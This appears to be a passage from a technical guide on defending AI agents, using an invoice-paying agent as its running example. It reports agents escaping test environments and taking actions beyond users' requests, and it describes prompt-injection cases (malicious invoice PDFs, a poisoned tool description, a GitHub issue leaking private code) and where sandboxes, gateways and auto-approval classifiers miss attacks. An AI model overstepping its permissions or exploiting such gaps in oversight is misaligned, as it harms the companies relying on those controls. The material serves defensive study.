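Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which gives a better test. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%), though many of those decisions were easy because few servers need a camera or a microphone. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions, which could stop part of a server from working, and six were unnecessary permissions, which would give a server too much access. None of the developers who replied had pointed out a missing permission, so they may not have checked the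 manifests closely before approving them.

Noyan's classifier had to predict what a task needs. Predicting a server's permissions is easier because software can examine the server's code beforehand. The manifest also covers less, since it can establish that a server reads files but the clerk still has to choose the right folder. A single tester gave these consents in the security tests, so the results don't show how carefully ordinary employees would choose.

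The researchers ran AgentBound against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight of the attacks, including attempts to use unauthorised files and to contact unlisted addresses. It failed to stop five. The last server combined several attacks, only some of which AgentBound could prevent.

One of the failures involved a server that tells the time. Its tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which the agent made through a different, legitimate server. That server contacted only its permitted service, so AgentBound had nothing to block. Bühler and colleagues accept that their system can't prevent attacks that stay within the declared permissions. A container also wouldn't prevent payment to a changed bank account in the invoice case, because it can't verify which account belongs to the supplier.

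AgentBound also leaves a gap at start-up, because it installs the server's package before restricting the network so that the installation can download files. Packages can run code while they install, so a malicious one might act before the restriction takes effect. A company could install and check packages beforehand in a container without any company data or keys.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached real outside systems from test environments. Companies therefore have to configure each boundary deliberately and test it before relying on it. For the invoice agent, a test program should try to open forbidden folders, look up an outside address and connect to a site that isn't on the list. Every attempt should fail, and the administrator should repeat the test whenever the policy or the sandbox software changes.

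## Policies on tool calls and requests for human approval

A sandbox can limit the invoice agent's network access to the accounting system, but it can't distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to an attacker, because both requests go to the same address. A tool gateway can, because it receives the tool's name and the values the model supplied for each call. The company gives the gateway a *policy*, a set of rules it uses to allow each call, deny it or ask a person to decide.

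### One call through the gateway

1. The harness sends the gateway a tool name and its arguments, such as `pay_invoice` with an order number, an amount and a bank account. A token with the request identifies the agent, the clerk and the task.
2. The gateway checks the token and looks up any other facts the rules need, such as the bank account in the supplier's record.
3. It compares the call and these facts with the rules.
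4. If the answer is allow, it attaches the credential and passes the call on. If the answer is deny, it returns an error to the agent. If the answer is ask, it stores the call, sends a request to a person and, after approval, runs the stored call.

The gateway must run the stored call because a hijacked agent could otherwise get approval for one payment and submit another. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate service holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation.

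A short policy for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
agent: invoice-agent    task: pay matching invoices

deny   pay_invoice      if amount > 5000
deny   pay_invoice      if amount != order.amount
deny   pay_invoice      if account != supplier.account
ask    renew_contract   approver: budget owner
allow  pay_invoice      if order.status = open
allow  read_order
```

The gateway applies the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and denies any call that matches none of them. The amount and account come from the call, while the order and supplier values come from the accounting system.

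| Call | What the gateway finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 2,400 euros for order 118 to the account ending in 07 | The order is open, the amount matches, and the supplier's account ends in 07 | Allow |
| Pay 1,900 euros for order 121 to the account ending in 52 | The order is open and the amount matches, but the supplier's account ends in 18 | Deny |
| Renew the document-signing contract for 900 euros | Every renewal needs the budget owner's approval | Ask |

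A malicious PDF with new bank details could lead to the second call. The rule works because the gateway gets the correct account from the supplier's record. If the gateway relied on the agent to compare the accounts, a hijacked agent could falsely report a match. The rule about amounts also stops the dishonest supplier's inflated invoice, which would have passed every token check.

A payment limit wouldn't catch a contract renewal, so the policy has a separate rule for renewals. That rule works only if the agent renews contracts through a dedicated tool. An agent that operates a browser could bypass the rule by renewing on the vendor's website. A general command-line tool causes a similar problem because the rules would have to cover any command the model might write. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called AC4A that maps an application's operations to the permissions they require, but each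 application has to supply that mapping.

Restrictions can also get lost after the gateway has approved a call. In an example from the same survey, a policy lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the mail service receives a credential with general permission to send mail. Unless another component checks the recipient and content, the mail service will also send the summary to Bob if the agent requests it.

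### How Progent writes and updates rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that checks tool calls in much the same way. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, which can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. Progent applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or, by default, return an error with the reason and an instruction to try another way of finishing the task.

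Before the agent starts each task, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. Like Noyan's classifier, it doesn't see any outside content at this stage, so an injection in a document can't affect the first policy. Shi and colleagues assume that the request itself is harmless, which was not the case in Anthropic's staff test.

The first policy may not cover the whole task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so it needs permission to read more emails and post a message. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent receives both the legitimate request and the malicious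 one as text returned by a tool.

Progent separates updates that add permissions from those that don't. Let *C(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* permits. When the language model proposes a new policy *P′*, Progent applies it automatically only if

*C(P′) ⊆ C(P)*

This means that the old policy, *P*, already permitted every call that the new policy, *P′*, permits. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that *P′* permits and *P* doesn't. If such a call exists, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. In the example, Progent can immediately restrict Slack messages to the user's own account, but it needs approval before it can let the agent send email.

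Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with injected instructions. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, which also wrote the policies.

| Set-up on AgentDojo | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
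| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, let more attacks through and prevented more legitimate work.

The main result of 1.0% comes from a set-up that approved every expansion, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the reduction came from the policies the language model wrote. The check protects against that model's mistakes only if the approver notices them. The 0% result assumes a careful reviewer who never permits money transfers to arbitrary recipients and rejects malicious addresses. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer would have had fairly few to consider.

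In another test, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Three kinds of attack aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced the ASB attack success rate to zero.

Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions. An attacker might persuade a travel agent to book one permitted hotel instead of another. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from AgentDojo. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers or its clicks on a screen. One version runs as a proxy and needs no change to the agent's code, but it can't control tools built into the agent.

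### Where the rules come from

Administrators are the obvious people to write rules that apply to every task, such as the 5,000-euro limit. They can already write access rules in Cedar, a language for authorisation policies, or in the policy languages of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. Shi and colleagues argue that these languages don't suit the changing behaviour of agents. Their argument is weaker for the invoice policy above, because its rules stay the same throughout the task.

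A mistake in an administrator's rule affects every task until someone corrects it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are difficult to write by hand. Broad rules are also risky in Progent because a company's general rules take precedence over the policy for the task. If an administrator allows every agent to read the supplier list, the task policy can't withdraw that permission, even when a clerk has only asked the agent to rename some scans.

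A user's request can provide narrower limits. If the clerk selects twelve invoices and asks the agent to pay them, the gateway can check each payment against that selection. But requests are often vaguer, such as "deal with these invoices". The limits in a request also aren't enforced until a person or program turns them into a rule, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

A model can turn a vague request into rules, as in Progent, but it may misinterpret the request or rely on the wrong text. If the model updates the rules after reading tool results, an attacker can try to influence the update. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that such an update could loosen Progent's restrictions. The paper appears to describe an earlier version of Progent, which lacked the solver's check for updates that expand permissions.

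Zhou and Zhang suggest limiting what each source of information can be used to decide. If the user has already permitted a message to Alice, the agent may get her address from a trusted directory. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent needs a new permission, which the document can't grant just because it is relevant to the task.

A policy that grants only the permissions an agent's plan needs can still be too broad, because the plan itself may need more access than the task does. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent can prepare a report on the company's own computer or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it receives, even though the first would produce an equally good report.

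### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes showing the agent the drawbacks of each permission before it chooses a plan. The paper cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

In an October 2026 proposal, an agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions. Its owner sets an *envelope*, which contains everything the agent may acquire without a policy change. The company's security staff set a *ceiling* of combinations that the agent must never hold, such as untrusted input and sensitive data together with a way to send data out or change another system. The ceiling covers everything the agent has held in the session, because giving up access to a file doesn't remove the file's contents from the model's context.

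Permissions above the baseline use up a budget that refills over time. Their cost per minute is

*ρ = s × Σ(h × w)*

Here *w* is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* increases when the agent makes repeated requests, and *s* increases as the session approaches the ceiling. The value of *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three forbidden properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the remaining budget. In the paper's example, read permissions last at most 60 minutes and write permissions at most 20 minutes, and the agent can return either early to save budget.

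Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that no longer builds. If it reads the code first and then holds write access for only six minutes, it uses 93 units of its budget. Requesting both read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. In a second scenario, an agent is supposed to summarise a list of issues, but an injected instruction tells it to collect private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication throughout, but the agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs short. The owner then receives a single request for access to 22 more, which looks suspicious for a summarising task.

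These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative settings. Parkinson and colleagues did not test real agents, and they leave open whether models would respond to the costs or still complete as many tasks. Their proposed experiments would compare visible costs alone with visible costs backed by an enforced budget. A budget also limits how long an agent holds access but not how much harm it does in that time, since an agent can leak a file in seconds.

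The ceiling would be a problem for the invoice agent, whose normal work combines all three properties. It reads PDFs from outsiders, uses suppliers' bank details and makes payments. Parkinson and colleagues accept that some legitimate work would need either the owner's approval for each use or a trusted step that passes cleaned data to a separate session. For example, one session could read the PDF and pass on only an order number and an amount, and another could check these values and pay.

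### Permissions that are harmless alone

Suppose a second agent updates supplier records from incoming letters. It can't make payments, and the invoice agent can't change records. An attacker sends a letter that gets the second agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The invoice agent then pays a genuine invoice to the account on record, so the gateway allows the payment. The attacker receives the money even though each agent stayed within its permissions.

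Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such combinations before the agents start work. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only arrows between agents whose permissions reach sufficiently distant parts of the company. The distance between two resources is

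*d = F × 2^−(2D+1)*

*D* is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 for their sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, sensitive resources in finance and engineering share only the operations division, one level below the top, so their distance is about 0.219. Two equally sensitive resources in the same finance team are about 0.014 apart. The company chooses the threshold for an arrow, and the example uses the finance-engineering distance.

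The method then checks whether connected agents could get around a separation of duties. For example, one agent needs permission to access a release, and another decides whether to grant it. The first can't approve its own request, but it writes the evidence the second uses to decide. A review of each agent's permissions could easily miss this.

Parisel has not tested the method on a real company. The method identifies possible influence, not actual attacks, and at the example's threshold it would miss the supplier fraud if both agents work only within finance. A lower threshold would catch that connection but produce more arrows for someone to review.

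A history-based checker looks for combinations of calls while the agents are running. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that record earlier calls and compare new ones with the record. To guard against the supplier fraud, a company could require approval for any payment to an account that changed within the last 30 days. The checker would need access to the accounting program's change log to detect every change, including those the clerk makes directly in that program.

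Agents that share a limit need a common record of how much of it they have used. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one, so together they can buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step.

An agent that repeats a payment after receiving no reply may pay twice, since the first attempt may have succeeded. Ordinary software can send the same identifier with both attempts so that the accounting system recognises the duplicate. A language model may change the amount, split the payment or use another tool the second time, so the identifier may no longer match.

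### Tools that change after approval

Policy rules refer to tools by name, but an update can change what a tool does. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action or a new destination after an update. It recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. A gateway can help by saving the tool's description and argument list at approval and comparing them with the current version before each use. Zhou and Zhang describe a related design, ETDI, in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition along with the permissions it requires.

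Comparing tool definitions won't catch every change, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Pinning a local tool to one version prevents this, but with a remote tool the company largely depends on the operator to announce the change.

The review should also cover the agent's other tools. Adding a function for emailing copies to a PDF reader may be harmless if the agent handles only public brochures, but if the agent can also read the supplier list, the function creates a new way to leak it. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as well as each tool on its own.

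### Approval fatigue and automated reviewers

The "ask" answer is useful only if the person considers the request. *Approval fatigue* means that people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are probably for safe commands.

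Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command among the prompts. According to Hyrax, 143 of 1,053 testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than employees working with their own company's data, but the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

*Auto mode* replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe. In the same test, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and its success rate didn't fall during long sessions. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and Team plans, but companies on the Enterprise plan still have to turn it on.

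Other tests give less favourable results. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes earlier figures from Anthropic on actions that went beyond the user's request. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running and updating software systems.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
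|---|---|
| Human testers, dangerous command among routine prompts | 86% |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks in the stress test | 81% |

The tests used different actions, so their percentages don't show whether auto mode became better or worse. They suggest that auto mode handles clearly dangerous commands much better than cases where the user's permission is unclear. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or it knows too little about the company's systems. The contract renewal is such a case, because the classifier would need to know who may sign contracts.

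Other misses in the stress test happened because the agent made risky changes by editing files. Those edits never reached the classifier, so a more accurate classifier would not have caught them.

False alarms seem less of a problem. In the earlier figures, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and recommended using it in isolated environments. An 11% miss rate is also too high for a control that has to stop every fraudulent payment. If the misses were independent, at least one of ten dangerous commands would get through about 69% of the time.

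### Asking less often

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts by making many actions safe enough to run without approval. If the program that extracts text from PDFs has no network access and can write only to one folder, the clerk doesn't need to approve each of its commands. The agent has to ask only when it needs something outside those limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A sandbox also does little to make payments safe, since their effects occur outside it, in the accounting system.

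People may also pay more attention if they review a whole plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent can only read files and ask questions at first, then presents a plan before it changes anything. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This shows that users don't approve plans automatically, but they may reject many because they want a different technical solution, so it doesn't show that they would notice an attack. Anthropic cautions in its filing to NIST that a plan has to be short enough to read.

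For the invoice agent, the clerk could approve a list of twelve payments, each with a supplier, an amount and an account. An injection might still change what the agent tries to do afterwards, so the gateway has to turn the approved list into rules. These could allow the twelve payments and require approval for any others. The gateway should take the account numbers from the supplier records, since the PDFs may contain false ones.

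The remaining approval prompts can focus on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending money to a new account. A tool's description in MCP can mark the tool as destructive, but Anthropic warns that neither these labels nor the model's judgment is fully reliable. How serious an action is often depends on the company. For example, deleting a database may be routine if it holds test data, but not if it holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

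According to Anthropic's filing, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic takes this as a reason to make agents easier to follow and stop. Relying on interruption works for a long programming task, where the user can notice a wrong direction and undo the changes, but less well for a bank transfer, which may be final before anyone sees it.

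A clerk who sees only "Allow the accounting tool?" has almost no information to base a decision on. OpenAI recommends that approval requests show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Parkinson and colleagues add that this information should come from the system that controls access, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading explanation. For the changed bank account, the gateway could show the old and new account numbers, who made the change and when, and the phone number on file before the change. The payment should stay blocked until someone has called that number.

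## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The invoice agent may read the supplier list and send email to suppliers, but it must not email the list to an address it found in a supplier's PDF. Permissions don't prevent this, because the agent needs both the list and email to do its work. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail doesn't prevent it either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can make an agent send out sensitive data in a plausible-looking email.

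*Information-flow control* means labelling data by source and sensitivity, and enforcing rules on which data may influence an action or leave the system. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and several research groups have recently adapted it to agents.

### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses labels with two parts. *Integrity* is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with the data. *Confidentiality* is the set *R* of people who may read the data.

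When the agent produces new data from two sources, software outside the model gives the result this label:

*(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)*

The symbol ⊔ means "take the stricter of the two". The result is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. Since it is hard to tell which parts of its context a language model used, the software assumes that the model used all of it.

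| Data in the agent's context | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier list | Trusted | Finance staff |
| A PDF from supplier A | Untrusted | Finance staff and supplier A |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | Finance staff |

The software then checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for email. The agent may send a message if the decision to send it came from a trusted context or if every recipient may read the contents.

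Suppose the malicious PDF gets the agent to try to email the supplier list to an outside address. The software blocks the email without having to recognise the attack, because the context is now untrusted and the recipient doesn't work in finance. If the agent has read only the clerk's request and the PDF, it can still answer supplier A about that invoice, because supplier A may read everything in the context. The clerk can also ask the agent to send the supplier list to the company's auditor, provided the agent hasn't opened any PDFs yet. The auditor isn't an authorised reader, but the request came from a trusted context, so the rule treats the disclosure as intentional.

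The same labels can prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has written to him about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its replies carry the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the figures to Marco without asking.

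These rules also block the invoice agent's main job, because opening a PDF makes its context untrusted and it can then no longer pay anyone. To pay invoices, the agent has to use the PDF without showing its text to the model that decides on payments.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan, calls the tools and records where each value came from.

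For the invoice agent, a plan could look roughly like this:

```
for order in open_orders():
    pdf    = find_invoice(order.number)
    amount = reader(pdf, "total amount")
    if amount == order.amount:
        pay(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
```

The planning model writes the plan before anyone opens a PDF. An instruction hidden in the PDF can make the reading model return a wrong amount, but it can't add an email to the plan. The account number and the amount to pay come from the accounting system, so the PDF can influence only whether the agent pays an existing order.

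This protection depends on how the plan uses the values. If the plan took the account number from the PDF, it could pay the attacker. CaMeL therefore also checks each tool call against a policy before running it, and that policy could include a rule about bank accounts like the gateway's.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. The agent can compare two amounts, since the comparison is part of the plan, but it can't carry out a to-do list that it hasn't read yet.

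Costa and colleagues designed FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) to be more flexible. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a separate model, which has no tools, a question about the data.

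The planning model can also read the variable's contents. This makes its context untrusted and restricts what it may do next, unless the policy makes an exception for answers that carry very little information. For example, the agent might check whether an email contains a meeting request and accept only "yes" or "no". The answer still comes from untrusted text, but it is too short to contain an instruction. FIDES records the answer's type in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer and reject free text.

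### The cost in completed tasks

Both designs have been tested on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's result as stopping nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues, however, put the loss for designs of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, at up to 30% of completed tasks.

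Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on the benchmark's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are for runs without attacks:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

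The zeros are based on the researchers' own count. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them, for instance because the policy permitted the action. Without its checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, about as many as a simple defence that removes unneeded tools. Hiding data from the planning model is therefore not enough if the model can still access it.

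With GPT-4o, the average share of tasks completed across the four groups fell from 84% to 50%, a loss the paper calls "modest". OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better. With label checks off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used o1, so part of the loss with GPT-4o came from that model's difficulty in handling variables. The checks caused the rest, and a better model can't remove all of that loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

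The labels in this test were also unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

More specific rules may let an agent complete more tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a system called FORGE enforced two policies on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under rules about the origin of individual actions and arguments. Such rules help with the invoice plan because they can accept an untrusted amount for the comparison while requiring a trusted account number for the payment.

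Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair to label checks because the benchmark lets an ordinary agent act freely, when it would normally ask a person to approve each consequential action. So they measured the share of tasks each agent completed without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%.

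Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and rules so that the model can avoid unnecessary violations. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, meaning to accept it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

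On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. An ordinary agent was hijacked in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. However, the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires reading what strangers have written. Processing invoices is harder because the agent has to read text that outsiders wrote.

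None of these tests covers every kind of harm. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume that the user and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so they would not reliably have stopped the attack in Anthropic's staff test, in which the user pasted in the instructions. Label checks also can't detect an unwanted contract renewal if the agent decided on it in a trusted context.

### A leak from private code repositories

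In 2025, researchers showed how a coding assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server could leak a company's private code. An attacker opens an issue in one of the company's public repositories, asking for information from a private repository. An employee with access to both has the assistant handle the issue. The assistant reads the private repository and posts what it finds as a public comment.

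Every permission check passes, because the employee may read private code and write public comments. Nothing separated the two repositories within a single session. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, responded by working with it to add optional labels to the MCP server's results. Content from public repositories is labeled "public, untrusted", and content from private ones "private, trusted". An agent that has read both kinds can then no longer post publicly on its own, while one that works only on public or only on private repositories can carry on as before.

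These labels are coarse. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, any instructions hidden in the report would count as trusted.

A year later, a similar leak turned up in another GitHub product, again in a demonstration. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that the security company Noma disclosed it in July 2026 under the name GitLost. A public issue steered an automated agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments.

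GitHub's automated workflows also offer *integrity filtering*, which removes risky content before the model receives it. According to GitHub, a gateway judges each issue or comment by its author's relationship to the project and by whether the content has been merged into the main branch. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes this as a simple layer on top of information-flow control and compares it to FIDES. Filtering works well for an agent that updates documentation from colleagues' changes. An agent that sorts bug reports from strangers has to read them, so it needs other limits, such as access to only one repository.

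### What companies can use in 2026

FIDES has moved from research into a product. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the main model. GitHub's Copilot CLI also has experimental label checks, but they cover only some tools from GitHub's own MCP server. Microsoft gives no figures for how many companies use either.

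Other successors are still research systems and mostly extend the labels to places that CaMeL and FIDES don't cover. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and data in separate channels when one agent passes work to another, and GAAP, which records what an agent has disclosed across tasks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

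### Objections and replies

Labels tend to spread until the agent can do very little. In Agent Framework, a single untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Storing such text in variables delays this, and a company could start a new session for each invoice. Another technique works out which inputs influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those inputs alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that methods using variables or repeated runs slow agents down considerably.

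Even FIDES doesn't track every influence. It follows data that the agent copies or processes, but someone who can observe the agent's actions may learn something from the order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would essentially require banning all publicly visible actions once the agent reads anything secret.

Exceptions are harder to handle because someone must have the authority to make them. When a clerk endorses a supplier's email, she vouches for all its text, including any instructions she didn't notice, and the agent can then act on it without further approval. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users the labels and the data's origin but leave the design of such prompts to future work. They deliberately omit *declassification*, a general permission to release confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

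Short answers don't solve the problem of authority either. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent asking whether a draft "is approved for external release". A "yes" is too short to contain an injection, but it can still lead to the release of a confidential document, so it has to come from someone entitled to approve the release. The invoice plan relies on a similar yes-or-no result, but is reasonably safe because the PDF can at most trigger payment of an order the company has already placed, at the agreed price and to the account on record.

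*APPA* (2026) proposes a more formal way to handle exceptions. The company must register in advance who may authorise what and which steps a workflow requires. If the labels block an action, the system looks for a permitted way to continue instead of asking whichever employee is using the agent. Any exception it grants applies to one tool call.

Some data is also hard to label. An accounting system can return the supplier's name, the amount and the account number as separate fields, each with its own label. A screenshot mixes the program's own buttons with text that a stranger may have written. In the WASP test, Prudentia received each page as structured text, in which the researchers marked users' posts as untrusted and everything else as trusted. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES assume that a tool's functions have a clear meaning, which clicks and keystrokes lack.

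Agent Framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public, so if a developer forgot to label the program that reads PDFs, a malicious invoice would get through. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would be safer for the invoice agent but would block more actions when tools are unlabelled. A shared standard would reduce the work of labelling, but in March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog still listed labels for trusted and secret data as proposals.

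### Why the agent itself has to change

An operating system can record that the invoice agent opened a supplier's PDF and the supplier list. It can't determine which of them led to the next payment request, because both texts went into the same model context, often on another company's server. It could only label the whole process untrusted and confidential, and would then have to refuse every payment, including the ones the clerk asked for.

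To do better, the harness has to keep untrusted values in variables, send them to a separate model and attach labels to every tool call. The tools also have to supply labels. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for MCP servers that don't supply their own, but for each tool someone must describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels on and choose a policy. The harness still has to carry the labels from one call to the next.

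Controls outside the agent can act on whole sessions or whole documents. GitHub's filter removes an issue before the model reads it, and Sierra's gateway blocks a second customer's data for the rest of a session. Neither can let the agent use the amount in a PDF while ignoring the instructions next to it.

An operating system can, however, enforce a separation that the harness has already made, as with the sandboxed program that extracts amounts from PDFs. A malicious PDF that took over this program could make it return a false amount but could not steal the supplier list, because the program has no access to it.

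## Central management, audit records and revocation

An engineer who installs one invoice agent can check its sandbox, read its log and switch it off. This no longer works when a company has hundreds of agents, some of which employees installed without telling anyone, so the security team needs a list of the agents and the people responsible for them, a way to send rules to every device, records of what the agents did, and a quick way to stop one.

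### Finding the agents

OpenAI recommends an *agent inventory* that lists each agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The invoice agent's entry could name the head of accounts as owner, list the invoice folder, the mail server and the accounting system as what it can reach, and include payments of up to 5,000 euros among its permitted actions.

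Many companies don't have a complete list of the agents they run. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) cites an April report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents running and 65% had had an agent-related security incident in the previous year. Airlock Digital, which sells software for finding agents, used these figures in an announcement and had a reason to choose alarming ones.

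Agent 365 is Microsoft's packaged system for managing agents. It combines Entra for managing identities, Intune for managing devices, and Defender for security. According to Microsoft (2026), it became generally available on 1 May at 15 dollars per user per month.

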